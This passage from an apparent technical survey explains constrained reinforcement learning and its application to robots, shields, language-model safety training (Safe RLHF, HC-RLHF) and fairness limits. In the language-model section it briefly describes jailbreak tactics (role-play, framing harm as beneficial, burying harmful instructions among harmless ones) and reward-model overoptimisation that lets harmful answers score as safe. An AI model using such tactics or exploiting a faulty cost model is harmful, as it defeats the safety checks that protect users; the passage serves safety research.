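The computer program adds further errors. According to *TRC* (2023), CPO solves each update with straight-line approximations of the return and the cost and a quadratic approximation of the distance between policies. Suppose a single number x describes the policy, the current policy is x = 0, and the true cost is 20 + 10x + 20x². The straight line at x = 0 is 20 + 10x, so a step to x = 0.5 has a predicted cost of 25, exactly the limit, but a true cost of 30. A step to x = 0.25 has an error of 1.25 instead of 5, which is why small steps are safer.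 The program also estimates the advantages from a limited number of runs, whereas the theorem assumes exact averages.

### The 2019 comparison and later results

Achiam and colleagues reported that CPO trained neural networks with thousands of parameters on simulated locomotion tasks while enforcing the constraints. Two years later, Achiam helped test CPO on Safety Gym against Lagrangian versions of two standard algorithms, TRPO and PPO. The team also ran TRPO and PPO without constraints, to confirm that learning to do a task well does not automatically make a robot safe. To the researchers' surprise, CPO did poorly compared with the Lagrangian methods.

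The likely reason is how each algorithm sets its penalty. CPO calculates a new coefficient from scratch at every update, as Ray and colleagues point out, so if its predictions are consistently too low, it repeats the same mistake. A Lagrangian multiplier carries over from one update to the next and keeps rising as long as the measured cost is above the limit, whatever the cause. The Lagrangian method can therefore end up closer to the limit than CPO, even though only CPO has a theorem about individual updates. In their table of algorithms, Wachi and colleagues list neither CPO nor the Lagrangian version of TRPO as having a theoretical guarantee of safety.

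That comparison is now seven years old, and researchers have since built larger test suites, including *GUARD* (2023), which extends Safety Gym. In the 2026 navigation tests by Tetteh and Fleming, most policies still exceeded their average budget, and even a CPO policy that met it went far over in its worst runs.

A limit on average cost still allows very high costs on some runs. A robot with no cost on 95% of runs and a cost of 500 on the other 5% averages exactly 25, so it meets a limit of 25. If costs are never negative, the limit constrains individual runs only through Markov's inequality, which allows at most one run in ten to cost 250 or more and at most one in a hundred to cost 2,500 or more. *TRC* instead applies the trust-region approach to the average cost over the worst runs, so low costs on other runs cannot offset them.

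### Limits at every step

Safe behavior at other times does not offset some harms, such as a car's near miss with a pedestrian. For such harms, *Absolute State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2024) limits the largest cost at any step of a run.

Reinforcement learning is designed to work with sums, so the method rewrites the maximum cost as a sum. At each step it counts only the amount by which the cost exceeds the previous highest cost. If a robot intrudes into a forbidden zone by 2, 5, 3 and 9 centimetres at successive steps, the amounts are 2, 3, 0 and 4, which add up to the maximum of 9. The information the robot receives about its situation must include the highest cost so far, because the next amount depends on it.

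An earlier method from the same group limited the average of this maximum, which again allows rare bad runs. The newer one adds a multiple of the variance and requires

mean + k × variance ≤ w,

where w is the largest permitted cost. If the worst intrusion in a run has mean 3 and variance 4, and k is 2, the left side is 11. By a standard inequality, the worst intrusion is then at most 11 centimetres in at least 1 − 1/(k² × 4 + 1), or about 94%, of runs.

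The published guarantee replaces the 4 in that formula with the smallest variance that any policy could have. A user who doesn't know the policy's own variance needs a value for this minimum. If the minimum is 1, the guaranteed share falls to 80%. Zhao and colleagues report high rewards and fewer violations than existing methods on simulated robots. They do not claim to prevent every violation, because they consider that impractical when the robot starts with no knowledge of how its surroundings behave.

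### A shield for a water tank

A designer who does have such knowledge can rule out violations before learning begins. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) illustrates this with a hot-water tank that holds up to 100 litres. A learner opens and closes the inlet valve and tries to save energy, without being told how the heater's energy consumption depends on the water level. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and the valve must keep each new setting for at least three seconds to limit wear.

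In linear temporal logic, the rule is

G(level > 0) ∧ G(level < 100)
∧ G((closed ∧ X open) → XX open ∧ XXX open)
∧ G((open ∧ X closed) → XX closed ∧ XXX closed),

where ∧ means "and" and → means "if … then". Each X moves one second ahead, so the second line requires a valve that opens in the next second to be open in the two seconds after that as well.

The designer also supplies an abstract model of the tank. In this model, between 0 and 1 litre flows out each second. Between 1 and 2 litres flow in each second while the valve is open, and none while it is closed. The model contains no probabilities and nothing about the heater. It can be crude, but it must include everything the real tank can do.

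A computer then treats the problem as a game. An opponent picks the flows within the stated ranges and the controller picks the valve setting. Each state of the game records the water level, the valve setting and how long the valve must still keep it. For the tank there are 602 states. The computer works backwards from the forbidden levels, measured here in whole litres:

- With one more second to stay open, 98 litres is already too much, because 2 more would make 100.
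- With two seconds to go, 96 is too much.
- With three seconds to go, 94 is too much.

Opening the valve is therefore safe only at 93 litres or below. Closing it commits the tank to three seconds without inflow, during which 3 litres may leave, so closing is safe only at 4 litres or above. The computer removes losing states in this way until none remain. In each state that is left, an action is safe if it leads to another of these states whatever the opponent does. Every such state has at least one safe action, so the controller always has one available.

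The shield prevents the valve from opening at 94 litres, even though the tank might not overflow, because by the time the level reached 99 it would be too late to close the valve. A learner with only a penalty for overflowing would have to let the tank overflow to discover this.

### What happens to a forbidden action

Alshiekh and colleagues describe two places to put the shield. It can go before the learner and remove unsafe actions from the list of choices, or go after the learner and replace any unsafe action the learner proposes with a safe one. With two valve settings, the replacement is the other setting. With more actions, the learner can submit a ranking, and the shield executes the first safe action on it.

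When the shield replaces an action, the learner can record one of two rewards for the action it proposed. If it proposes opening the valve at 95 litres and the shield keeps the valve closed, "open" can receive either a penalty or the same reward that keeping the valve closed earned. Under the second rule, the learner may keep proposing unsafe actions indefinitely because it is not penalised for them. Even the penalty does not guarantee that the final policy is free of unsafe actions, so the shield must stay in place after training.

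The team tested shields on the tank, two grid worlds, a simulated car and the submarine game *Seaquest*. Each shield for the tank, the grid worlds and the car took about two seconds or less to compute. The car without a shield was still crashing at the end of training, while the shielded car never crashed. On the tank, learners found the best policy with or without a shield, but much sooner with one. In *Seaquest*, the shield prevented violations and made no difference to the score.

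Shields did not always lead to the best policy. In the larger grid, only the version that ranked three actions and gave no penalty for replacements found the shortest route.

### When the model is wrong

The shield's guarantee is stronger than the earlier ones in that it covers every run, including the first, with no chance of failure, however badly the learner behaves. But it holds only if the model is right. If a new pump can deliver 3 litres per second instead of 2, the shield still lets the valve open at 93 litres, and three seconds later the tank could hold 102.

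In the game used to construct the shield, any observation that contradicts the model counts as a win for the controller, because the proof only has to cover environments that fit the model. After that, every action also counts as winning. A shield built exactly this way would therefore stop forbidding anything once it had observed the tank do something impossible under the model, which is when an operator would most want caution. An engineer would have to add a separate alarm or an emergency shut-off.

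The experiments do not show how much this matters, since the grid-world shields used exact models and the *Seaquest* shield read the oxygen level and depth directly from the simulator. Alshiekh and colleagues call the need for a model the main downside of their approach, but argue that it is unavoidable because judging whether an action is safe requires some knowledge of its consequences. That is true, but the Lagrangian method, CPO and the method of Zhao and colleagues do not need such a model before training starts, and instead learn about hazards by encountering them during training.

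### Shields for probabilistic rules

Unlike the tank, which always has a safe option, a delivery drone in gusty wind may sometimes have none, and a shield that forbids every action with any chance of a crash could keep it on the ground. The natural alternative is to allow a crash with probability at most ν. Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) show in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* that this small change removes much of the appeal of shields.

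Earlier probabilistic shields judged each action separately and blocked it if it raised the risk too much compared with the safest action available, so small risks could accumulate. In one of the paper's examples, a policy can run a 10% risk at each of three steps, for a total of 1 − 0.9³, or 27.1%. Judging each step separately therefore cannot enforce a limit of 20% on the whole run.

A shield that remembers the whole run still has a problem. Suppose a gust carries a drone to place L or place R with probability 0.5 each. From either place, the drone can choose a harmless route or one that is certain to end in a crash, and ν is 0.5.

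| Policy | Crash probability | Permitted? |
|---|---|---|
| Fatal route at L only | 0.5 | yes |
| Fatal route at R only | 0.5 | yes |
| Fatal route at both | 1 | no |

When the drone is at L and proposes the fatal route, the shield has no information about what the drone would have done at R. If the shield intervenes at L, it interferes with the first policy, which was within the limit. If it never intervenes at L, it must intervene at R to enforce the limit, and then it interferes with the second policy, which was also within the limit. So no shield can enforce the limit without interfering with at least one acceptable policy. When a rule permits no risk, the 2017 shield enforces it without interfering with any acceptable policy.

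Heck and colleagues respond with shields that enforce the limit and interfere as little as they can. They start with a shield that allows only the safest actions. They then go through choices from a log of the policy's behaviour one at a time, approving each only if the worst policy that the enlarged shield would permit still stays within ν. The order matters because approving the fatal route at L first uses up the whole allowance, and the shield must then block it at R.

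The shield can also grow during use, but only between runs. If it changed during a run, it would allow the fatal route wherever the gust had taken the drone, and the crash probability would be 1 again.

The table gives results for policies trained only for reward. Each cell shows the probability of reaching a bad state and, for the shields, the share of proposed actions they allowed.

| Task | Limit ν | No shield | 2017-style shield | Step-by-step risk shield | New shield, built from logs |
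|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power management | 1% | 47.9% | 0%, 77% allowed | 47.9%, 100% allowed | 1.0%, 79% allowed |
| Slippery corridor | 10% | 12.5% | 0%, 2% allowed | 0%, 2% allowed | 10.0%, 20% allowed |
| Large drone task | 20% | 91.2% | 0%, 16% allowed | 13.9%, 92% allowed | 20.0%, 74% allowed |

In power management, the step-by-step shield allowed every action, and the risk was 48 times the limit. In the drone task, it allowed more actions than the new shield and stayed within the limit, but without guaranteeing that it would. For a drone that moved at random, the new shield built from logs allowed no more actions than the 2017-style one.

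These shields also need a more detailed model. The designer must know the probability of every outcome of every action, whereas for the tank the range of each flow was enough. Heck and colleagues assume full knowledge of the model throughout.

### Learning the model as well

*RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) aims to do without that knowledge. Its system learns two policies at once, one for the task and a backup trained only to avoid violations. Before each step, it estimates the probability of a violation if the robot takes the proposed action and then follows the backup. If the estimate is too high for that step, the backup chooses the action instead.

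The risks permitted at each step must add up to no more than the total limit. Splitting a 5% limit equally over 100 steps allows 0.05% per step. This is usually too cautious, because most steps carry no risk and their share goes unused. In practice, the researchers add the unused share to the allowance for later steps.

If the model is known, their theorem covers training from the first run. If the robot must learn the model, the guarantee begins only after it has tried every action in every situation often enough. The required number of visits grows with

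(H/ε′)² × S × ln(A × S / δ),

where H is the number of steps within which danger shows itself, ε′ is the permitted error, and S and A are the numbers of situations and actions. With H = 10, ε′ = 0.0005, 100 situations, four actions and δ = 0.05, this comes to about 360 billion visits for each combination, before an unstated constant factor. Until then the robot explores dangerous actions without a guarantee, which is the period that the limit was supposed to cover.

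The method did much better in experiments than this figure suggests. On small simulated tasks, it reached the required safety probability in almost all cases, and the exceptions were mostly larger problems. CPO and the Lagrangian versions of PPO and TRPO were less consistent, and when they met the requirement they often earned less reward. The comparison somewhat favours the newer method, because the older three limit an average cost while the test measured the probability of a violation. The scores also come from the last 100 runs of training, so they leave out early violations that Ray and colleagues' cost rate would have included.

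Goodall and Belardinelli also extended the method to Safety Gym, with camera images as input, and to *Seaquest*. In these environments, a neural network learns the model and predicts what might follow each action. They report fewer violations than similar methods that use the same kind of network, but the safety guarantee then holds only if the network's predictions are accurate. One of the *Seaquest* rules was also a weak test, because a learner with no constraint rarely broke it. The rule required the submarine to avoid enemies, watch its oxygen and surface only with a rescued diver on board, which a good player does anyway.

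## Language models trained under a limit on harmful answers

In the simulated robot tasks, the simulator counted every contact with a hazard. Harmful answers from a language model, a program that writes text in reply to a prompt, cannot be counted this way because people must judge whether an answer is harmful. Training produces far more answers than people can read, so researchers train a second model to imitate the human judgements and apply the safety limit to that model's scores.

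The reinforcement-learning problem itself is short. The prompt is the situation, the whole answer is the action, and the history ends after one step. The language model is the policy, since it gives every possible answer a probability. In the usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare two answers to the same prompt, and a reward model learns a score R that fits their choices:

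Pr(people prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(R(B) − R(A))).

A lead of 1 point corresponds to a 73% chance of being preferred, and a lead of 3 points to 95%. The language model then trains to earn higher scores, with a penalty for moving too far from its starting point.

### Separate scores for help and harm

A detailed answer to a question about committing a crime can be both more helpful and more harmful than a refusal, so people who must choose one better answer often disagree. In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) asked paid annotators to mark each answer as safe or unsafe, then rank the answers separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. An answer counted as safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories, such as violence, self-harm and violation of privacy. Agreement between annotators was 69% on helpfulness and 67% on safety, compared with 62% when they gave a single overall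 preference.

The helpfulness rankings train the reward model, and the harm rankings train a cost model, whose score C is higher for more harmful answers. The safety labels add a further term to the cost model's training error: ln(1 + exp(−C)) for a harmful answer and ln(1 + exp(C)) for a safe one. A harmful answer adds about 3.05 if C is −3, but about 0.05 if C is 3. This term pushes the scores of harmful answers above zero and those of safe answers below it.

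Ideally, no answer would have a cost above zero. Dai and his co-authors considered that hard to enforce with reinforcement learning, so they limited the average instead:

maximise E[R(x, y)] subject to E[C(x, y)] ≤ τ,

where x is the prompt, y is the answer and τ is the limit. They enforced it with the Lagrangian method, which raises the penalty weight while the measured cost is above the limit.

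A limit on the average cost is weaker here than it was for the robots. Their costs were never negative, so the limit also restricted how often a run could have a very high cost. A language model's very safe answers have negative costs, which offset the positive costs of harmful ones. If 20% of answers have a cost of 8 and the rest have a cost of −2, the average is 0. A lower τ should make harmful answers rarer, but it does not set a maximum share of harmful answers.

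The team trained Alpaca-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, in three rounds, with τ set to 0 in the first and −3 in the other two. Before the second and third rounds, they searched for prompts that still drew harmful answers and added them to the training set. Annotators judged 53.08% of Alpaca's answers to the evaluation prompts harmful, compared with 2.45% of the final model's. Elo ratings based on human judgments imply that the final model would win about 89% of comparisons with Alpaca on helpfulness and 80% on harmlessness.

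Dai and colleagues also tried seven fixed penalty weights between 0.01 and 100. The very low and very high weights improved one goal but worsened the other, and weights of 1 and 2 gave less improvement than the adjustable weight. These results fit the earlier argument against fixed penalties. But the 2.45% figure comes from one trained model on one set of prompts, and the method doesn't bound the probability that another run would produce a model over the limit.

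### A safety test for the finished model

Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues, a team that includes Philip Thomas, added such a limit in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*. Their algorithm, HC-RLHF, uses the constraint function

g = E[C(x, y)] − τ.

It splits the prompts into two parts, as the general-purpose Seldonian algorithm does with its data. Candidate selection trains the language model on one part, and the safety test uses the other.

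The test needs no importance sampling because researchers can have the new model answer the test prompts and score the answers without showing them to any user. A company cannot try out a marketing policy without visitors.

During training, HC-RLHF uses a deliberately pessimistic version of the limit:

average cost + K × standard deviation ≤ τ, with K = 4t/√B + 2t/√n.

Here B is the number of answers in a training step, n is the number in the safety test, and t comes from Student's t-test. The term 2t/√n is the doubled margin from the Seldonian algorithm. The other term, which is much larger, allows for the noise in a small batch.

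In the experiments, δ was 0.1, n was 4,000 and the computers processed 128 answers at a time. Taking 128 as B gives a K of about 0.5. If the standard deviation of the costs is 4, training must bring the average cost about 2 points below τ. The safety test then requires

average cost + t × standard deviation / √n ≤ τ,

which takes a margin of only 0.08. If the model fails, the algorithm returns No Solution Found.

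The theorem states that Pr(g(a(D)) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ, and its proof follows the argument given for the insulin algorithm. The theorem assumes that the test prompts are independent draws from the same distribution as the prompts users will later send, and that the costs are normally distributed. The t-test requires only that the average cost be normally distributed, which is a reasonable approximation with 4,000 answers unless a few extreme costs dominate the average.

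Chittepu and colleagues note that Hoeffding's inequality could replace the t-test if the costs have known bounds. The inequality was useless for long marketing histories, but it would be practical here. For costs within a range of 40 points, the margin with 4,000 answers would be about 0.68, well within the 2 points that training already aims for. Getting such a range would require capping the cost model's scores, which would understate how harmful the worst answers are.

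The safety test in the published pseudocode mistakenly compares the average cost with 0, even when τ is lower. The theorem holds only if the test first subtracts τ from the average cost. The mistake has no effect when τ is 0.

### Thirty trials and one comparison

The team trained three models, Qwen2-1.5B, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama3.2-3B. To measure how often HC-RLHF fails, it ran 30 trials with the smallest model, each on a resampled set of 1,000 prompts, with τ = 0 and δ = 0.1. Every candidate passed the safety test, and none exceeded the limit on a large separate set of prompts.

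If the true failure rate were 9.5%, 30 trials without a failure would still happen about 5% of the time. The result is just enough to support a failure rate below 10% at 95% confidence, and it could not support a stricter δ such as 0.05. The resampled sets also overlap, so the trials vary less than 30 fresh data sets would. The safety test rejected no models, so the trials give little evidence of how well it catches bad ones. They mainly show that pessimistic training produced models with low costs.

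In another experiment, the team trained Llama3.2-3B on 72,000 prompts, once for each method and limit.

| Limit τ | 0 | −4 | −7 | −9 | −12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | met | met | met | missed | missed |
| HC-RLHF | met | met | met | met | met |

Safe RLHF targets the limit itself, so even when it works well, the finished model may end up slightly above it, whereas HC-RLHF targets a lower value. Safe RLHF might also have met the last two limits with a target a couple of points lower, but a user would have had to guess how far to lower it. Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge that a single trial cannot establish a failure rate.

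They also asked GPT-4o mini, an OpenAI model, to compare the Llama models' answers to 100 new prompts. It rated HC-RLHF's answer more helpful 55 times and less helpful 30 times, and more harmless 46 times and less harmless 29 times. If the two models were equally harmless, a harmlessness gap at least this wide would occur about 6% of the time, so the evidence is stronger for greater helpfulness than for less harm.

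### Whether zero cost has a fixed meaning

HC-RLHF limits the average cost, but its cost model does not define which costs count as safe. Chittepu and colleagues trained the cost model on comparisons alone. They left out the terms for safety labels, which they say artificially raise the cost of harmful answers and lower the cost of harmless ones.

Those terms fixed the zero point of the scores. As *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, only differences between scores affect the predicted preferences, so adding the same constant to every score doesn't change them. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) makes the same point about the answers to a single prompt, so the constant can differ from prompt to prompt.

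Suppose that a prompt has two harmful answers, A and B, and that people usually consider A worse.

| | Cost of A | Cost of B | Predicted chance that people call A worse | Error from the safety labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost model 1 | 5 | 2 | 95% | 0.13 |
| Cost model 2 | −1 | −4 | 95% | 5.33 |

Both cost models fit the comparisons equally well, but the first scores both answers above the limit of 0 and the second scores both below it. The first model fits better only on the safety labels.

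Without labels, the position of zero depends on details of training, such as the network's starting values and any penalty on large scores. Dai and colleagues used such a penalty in their later rounds. For a prompt with two answers, the penalty alone would centre the scores on zero, so the less harmful answer would get a negative cost even if both were dangerous.

The theorem is still true as a statement about the cost model's scores. However, it does not show that an average cost below 0, or below −12, means that the answers are safe. A relative limit would avoid this problem:

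E[C(x, y_new) − C(x, y_old)] ≤ 0,

where the new and old models answer the same prompts. Any constant added to the scores for a prompt cancels out. The insulin specification had this form, since it compared the new policy's harm with the baseline's. The relative limit would guarantee only that the new model does no worse than the old one, on the cost model's scale.

### From the learned cost to real harm

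A cost model with a well-defined zero still makes mistakes. The cost model from the last round of Safe RLHF agreed with the annotators' safety labels on 85.88% of test answers and ranked 74.17% of pairs correctly. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025), which proposes a competing method, reports an expert's check of that cost model on answers to 1,000 prompts. The model marked only 94 answers as safe, and the expert found 8 of them unsafe. Among the answers that the new method's cost model marked as safe, the expert confirmed 714. This suggests that the older model rejected many harmless answers. The comparison comes from the developers of the rival method, so an independent check would be stronger evidence.

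Training can make such mistakes more common. Chittepu and colleagues describe a known problem in which a reward model's predicted reward keeps rising while the real quality of the answers falls. The same can happen with a cost model, because training favours answers with a low predicted cost, including harmful answers whose cost the model underestimates. For example, the first-round model in Safe RLHF sometimes refused to name an ideal murder weapon and then described several. A cost model that relied too much on the wording of refusals could give such an answer a low cost.

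The safety test cannot detect this problem because it uses the same cost model. Splitting the data guards against a language model that did well on the training prompts by chance, but a faulty cost model will make the same kinds of errors on new prompts. The insulin algorithm did not have this weakness because the simulator recorded blood sugar directly, and no dosing policy could change how it did so.

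People could instead judge the answers in the safety test. Suppose that g is the true share of answers that annotators would call harmful, minus 3%, and that they find 98 harmful answers among 4,000, or 2.45%, the same share as in the final Safe RLHF model. The usual approximate 95% upper bound on the harmful share is then about 2.85%, below the 3% limit, so the model passes. Labelling 4,000 answers takes much less work than collecting tens of thousands of comparisons for training. The guarantee would then concern human judgements, which are also imperfect, as the low agreement between annotators shows.

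### Prompts chosen to cause harm

The guarantee also assumes that the mix of prompts stays the same after release. Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge that harmful requests may become more common, or that users may reword them to avoid refusal. Deliberate attacks are a particular problem because the proof requires test prompts that do not depend on the candidate model, whereas an attacker studies the finished model and chooses prompts on which it fails.

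Dai and colleagues got harmful answers from their own models by asking them to play a role or to describe the good side of something harmful, or by hiding a harmful instruction among several harmless ones. Adding successful attacks to the training set helped in later rounds, but future attackers may use different prompts.

Even without attackers, a test of 4,000 prompts can miss rare harms. If one answer in 10,000 is seriously harmful, the test has about a 67% chance of including none. At that rate, a service that gives a million answers would produce about 100 seriously harmful ones. The average cost would barely reflect them, however accurate the cost model is.

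### Limiting how far a new model departs from a safe one

Conformal policy control, the method by which Prinster and colleagues move an untested policy back towards a safe one, also applies to language models. If π₀ is the safe policy, π is the new one and β is the cap on the ratio of their probabilities, the deployed policy is proportional to

min(π(y | x), β × π₀(y | x)).

Suppose a medical question has two possible answers, one cautious and one specific. The safe model gives the specific answer 20% of the time and the new model 80%. The specific answer is wrong 15% of the time, and the cautious one is never wrong.

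| Cap β | Share of specific answers | Share of wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 (same as the safe model) | 20% | 3% |
| 1 | 50% | 7.5% |
| 2 | 67% | 10% |
| 4 (same as the new model) | 80% | 12% |

If at most 8% of answers may be wrong, the highest acceptable cap in the table is 1. To apply a cap of β, the computer draws an answer from the new model and keeps it with probability min(1, βπ₀/π). Otherwise, it draws again. With a cap of 1, it keeps every cautious answer and a quarter of the specific ones. The method needs the exact probabilities that both models assign to an answer, and a strict cap can require many draws.

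In practice nobody knows the error rates in advance. The algorithm estimates them in four steps.

1. Collect answers from the safe model and record the loss for each, such as 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one.
2. For a low cap, reweight the answers by how much likelier the capped policy makes them, as in importance sampling.
3. Add one imaginary answer with the largest possible loss and a cautiously high weight, and compute the weighted average loss.
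4. Raise the cap gradually and stop before this average exceeds the permitted loss α.

With 200 equally weighted answers, the imaginary answer adds at most about half a percentage point to the estimated error rate. If it has ten times the weight of each other answer, it can add as much as about 5 points. A new policy that differs greatly from the safe one therefore needs much more data.

The theorem guarantees an expected loss of at most

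α + max(α, M − α) × ε,

where M is the largest possible loss. The number ε measures how much the chosen cap would change, on average and in relative terms, if one record were replaced. If α is 0.05, M is 1 and ε is 0.02, the limit becomes 0.069. The safe policy must itself meet the limit α. The proof also uses exact weights, which are impractical to compute after several rounds of improvement, so the program approximates them.

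Because this expectation also averages over data sets, the theorem does not limit how often a data set leads to a policy with a higher loss. HC-RLHF limits this frequency, but only for the learned cost. In a medical setting, conformal policy control could use a loss that doctors had checked directly, which would avoid the problem of an arbitrary zero.

### The medical question-answering test

The medical experiment in the same paper tested a related method that filters a model's answers without changing its policy. GPT-3.5 Turbo answered questions from four medical collections, and GPT-4o split the answers into separate claims, each of which had a confidence score. The filter removed claims that scored below a threshold, and the loss was the share of the remaining claims that were false.

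A stricter threshold can increase the share of false claims among those kept. Suppose an answer contains a false claim with a confidence of 90% and two true claims with confidences of 80% and 70%. A threshold of 65% keeps all three, so a third of them are false. At 75%, half are false, and at 85% only the false claim remains. Earlier conformal methods required a loss that never rises as the threshold becomes stricter. The new method starts with the strictest threshold and relaxes it only as long as the estimated loss stays within the limit.

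Prinster and colleagues tested 20 limits between 0.5% and 10%, averaging the results over 25 random splits of the data. The average share of false claims never exceeded the limit. The filter also kept at least as many true claims as two older methods, and often many more. One of the older methods, Learn Then Test, was more cautious and so discarded more true claims in this test. The researchers attribute its caution to its stronger, high-probability guarantee.

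The theorem for this filter requires the loss to change smoothly with the threshold, but the share of false claims jumps whenever the filter drops a claim. The medical result is therefore supported by experiments rather than by the theorem. Like the learned cost, the share of false claims also depends on a model's judgement. GPT-3.5 Turbo labelled claims as true or false by comparing them with reference answers that were partly written by language models.

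The researchers did test policy control itself on a very small language model (14 million parameters), which proposed sequences of symbols in an artificial design problem. The share of invalid sequences rose above 80% without control but followed the chosen limit with it. Moderate limits also slightly improved the designs because the model wasted fewer attempts on invalid sequences.

### Later theory and release tests

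Recent theoretical work tries to remove the learned reward model. *Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) treats a conversation as a continuing series of exchanges, whereas Safe RLHF considered a single answer. It proves that its two algorithms approach the best policy that stays within the limit, and it gives the rate at which they do so. The proof concerns the result of long training, so it does not replace testing a particular model before its release.

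Some methods that don't use a reward model must try slightly altered policies and ask people about the results, and these policies may break the limit on harmful answers. *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) presents an algorithm intended to keep all the altered policies within every harmlessness limit with high probability. This applies to language models the same requirement as for robots, that they stay within a limit while they learn.

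Similarly, outsiders cannot tell what passing a frontier laboratory's release test would guarantee unless the laboratory publishes the limit, the number of trials and the confidence level.

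## Loans and tutoring: fairness between groups as a constraint

The limits on low blood sugar, collisions and harmful answers apply to an average over everyone or everything the system deals with. That average can look good while one group does badly. Group fairness requires a stated statistic, such as the loan approval rate, to be similar across groups. A designer can write this requirement as a constraint function g like any other, but must first decide which statistic to compare. A policy that is fair by one statistic may be unfair by another.

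### Predicting students' grades

In their 2019 paper, Thomas and colleagues tested fairness constraints on the records of 43,303 students in Brazil. The task was to predict each student's average grade over the first three semesters of university, on a scale from 0 to 4, from scores on nine entrance exams. A university could use such predictions to filter applications. The team measured discrimination by

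d = E[predicted − actual grade | women] − E[predicted − actual grade | men].

A model that underrates women by 0.14 and overrates men by 0.13 has d = −0.27. The measure allows a model to predict higher grades for one sex if that sex actually gets higher grades.

Linear regression, a neural network and a random forest all had a d of −0.27 or −0.28, although none of them used the student's sex as an input. This could happen if, for example, women with a certain exam score go on to average 3.0 and men with the same score average 2.7. With equal numbers of each, a model given only the score predicts 2.85 for everyone, and d is −0.30. A model can reduce the gap, still without sex as an input, by giving more weight to the exams on which women do relatively well.

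The constrained algorithm used

g = |d| − 0.05

with δ = 0.05. Its three versions had a d between 0.01 and 0.03, and their predictions were slightly less accurate overall than those of the standard methods. Linear regression with a fixed penalty also came within the limit when the penalty weight was 1.0, but with a weight of 0.1 its d was −0.26.

Each run trained on all the students except one and predicted that student's grade. The 43,303 runs therefore used nearly identical data, so they are weak evidence of how often the algorithm would fail on a fresh data set. The simulated résumé problem gives better evidence, because the researchers could draw new data for each of 200 trials. The strict version of the algorithm never exceeded the limit of 0.1, but it needed about 300,000 applicants to return a solution in more than half of the trials. The approximate version needed about 10,000 and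 still failed in fewer than 5% of trials.

Grades also exist only for students who enrolled. For a university that used the model on all applicants, the guarantee would hold only if rejected applicants resembled the students in the records.

### Three definitions and two lending policies

Suppose a bank approves or refuses loans to people in groups A and B, and will tolerate a gap of at most ε between the groups. Three common definitions of fairness each give a constraint function.

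- Demographic parity compares approval rates: g = |Pr(approve | A) − Pr(approve | B)| − ε.
- Equal opportunity compares approval rates among people who would repay: g = |Pr(approve | A, would repay) − Pr(approve | B, would repay)| − ε.
- Equality of return compares average outcomes: g = |E[R | A] − E[R | B]| − ε, where R is the return from the applicant's point of view.

Groups A and B each have 1,000 loan applicants, of whom 600 in A and 300 in B would repay. A repaid loan raises the borrower's credit score by 50 points and a default lowers it by 100. The bank cannot tell exactly who will repay. Under policy 1, it approves, in both groups, 80% of those who would repay and 10% of those who would not. Under policy 2, it relaxes its standard for group B until both groups have the same approval rate.

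| | Policy 1 | Policy 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Group A: loans repaid, defaults | 480, 40 | 480, 40 |
| Group B: loans repaid, defaults | 240, 70 | 285, 235 |
| Approval rate in A and B | 52%, 31% | 52%, 52% |
| Approval among those who would repay, A and B | 80%, 80% | 80%, 95% |
| Average change in credit score, A and B | +20, +5 | +20, −9.25 |

With a tolerance of 5 percentage points, policy 1 satisfies equal opportunity and fails demographic parity, while policy 2 does the reverse. Both fail equality of return if the two groups' average changes in credit score may differ by at most 10 points. Under policy 2, group B ends up with lower credit scores than if the bank had lent to nobody.

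American anti-discrimination practice often uses a ratio instead of a difference. Under the 80% rule, the lower approval rate must be at least 80% of the higher one, so that

g = 0.8 − min(p_A / p_B, p_B / p_A),

where p_A and p_B are the approval rates. Policy 1 has a ratio of about 60% and fails. Machine-learning researchers use this rule to measure what they call disparate impact, although Thomas and colleagues caution that the researchers' version does not always match the legal one.

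### Five definitions on the student data

To test five definitions of fairness, the team changed the student task to predicting whether a grade would be at least 3.0. The definitions were disparate impact, demographic parity, equal opportunity, predictive equality and equalized odds. Predictive equality requires groups to have similar rates of positive predictions among people whose true outcome is negative, such as borrowers who would default. Equalized odds requires both equal opportunity and predictive equality.

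The user types the constraint as a formula. An example from UMass' *AI Safety*, a plain-language account by the same researchers, is

|FN[male] − FN[female]| ≤ 0.1,

where FN is the false negative rate, the share of students with good grades whom the model wrongly places in the low group. This is equal opportunity with a tolerance of 10 percentage points.

The safety test then needs an upper bound on the whole formula. A ratio of two rates has no unbiased estimate, so the algorithm computes a confidence interval for each rate and combines them. If one group's approval rate lies between 50% and 54% and the other's between 45% and 49%, the ratio is at least 45/54, or about 83%, and the model passes the 80% rule. The probability that either interval misses its true rate must be no more than the allowed failure probability δ.

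The researchers ran 250 trials for each definition and amount of data. They compared their algorithms with standard classifiers and two fairness methods of the time, Fairlearn and Fairness Constraints. The Seldonian and quasi-Seldonian algorithms kept their failure rates below 5% for all five definitions. The standard classifiers usually broke the limit however much data they had. Fairlearn and Fairness Constraints often broke it on small data sets, even for the definitions they were designed to enforce.

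Part of this difference arises because the Seldonian algorithms can return No Solution Found. The other methods always returned a model, so with little data they could fail where the Seldonian algorithms returned none. The Seldonian algorithms also had low accuracy in some of these cases. The other methods were also used to enforce fairness definitions they weren't designed for. Fairness Constraints was built for disparate impact, and Fairlearn used equalized odds as a stand-in for three of the other definitions. Thomas and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest building Fairlearn into a Seldonian algorithm. Fairlearn already estimates how unfair its models are but does not use the estimate to reject any.

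The tolerances in this experiment were loose. The limit for demographic parity was 15 percentage points, so a model that placed 60% of men and 45% of women in the high group would pass. The team chose these values for illustration and left real tolerances to be set for each application.

### One decision per person

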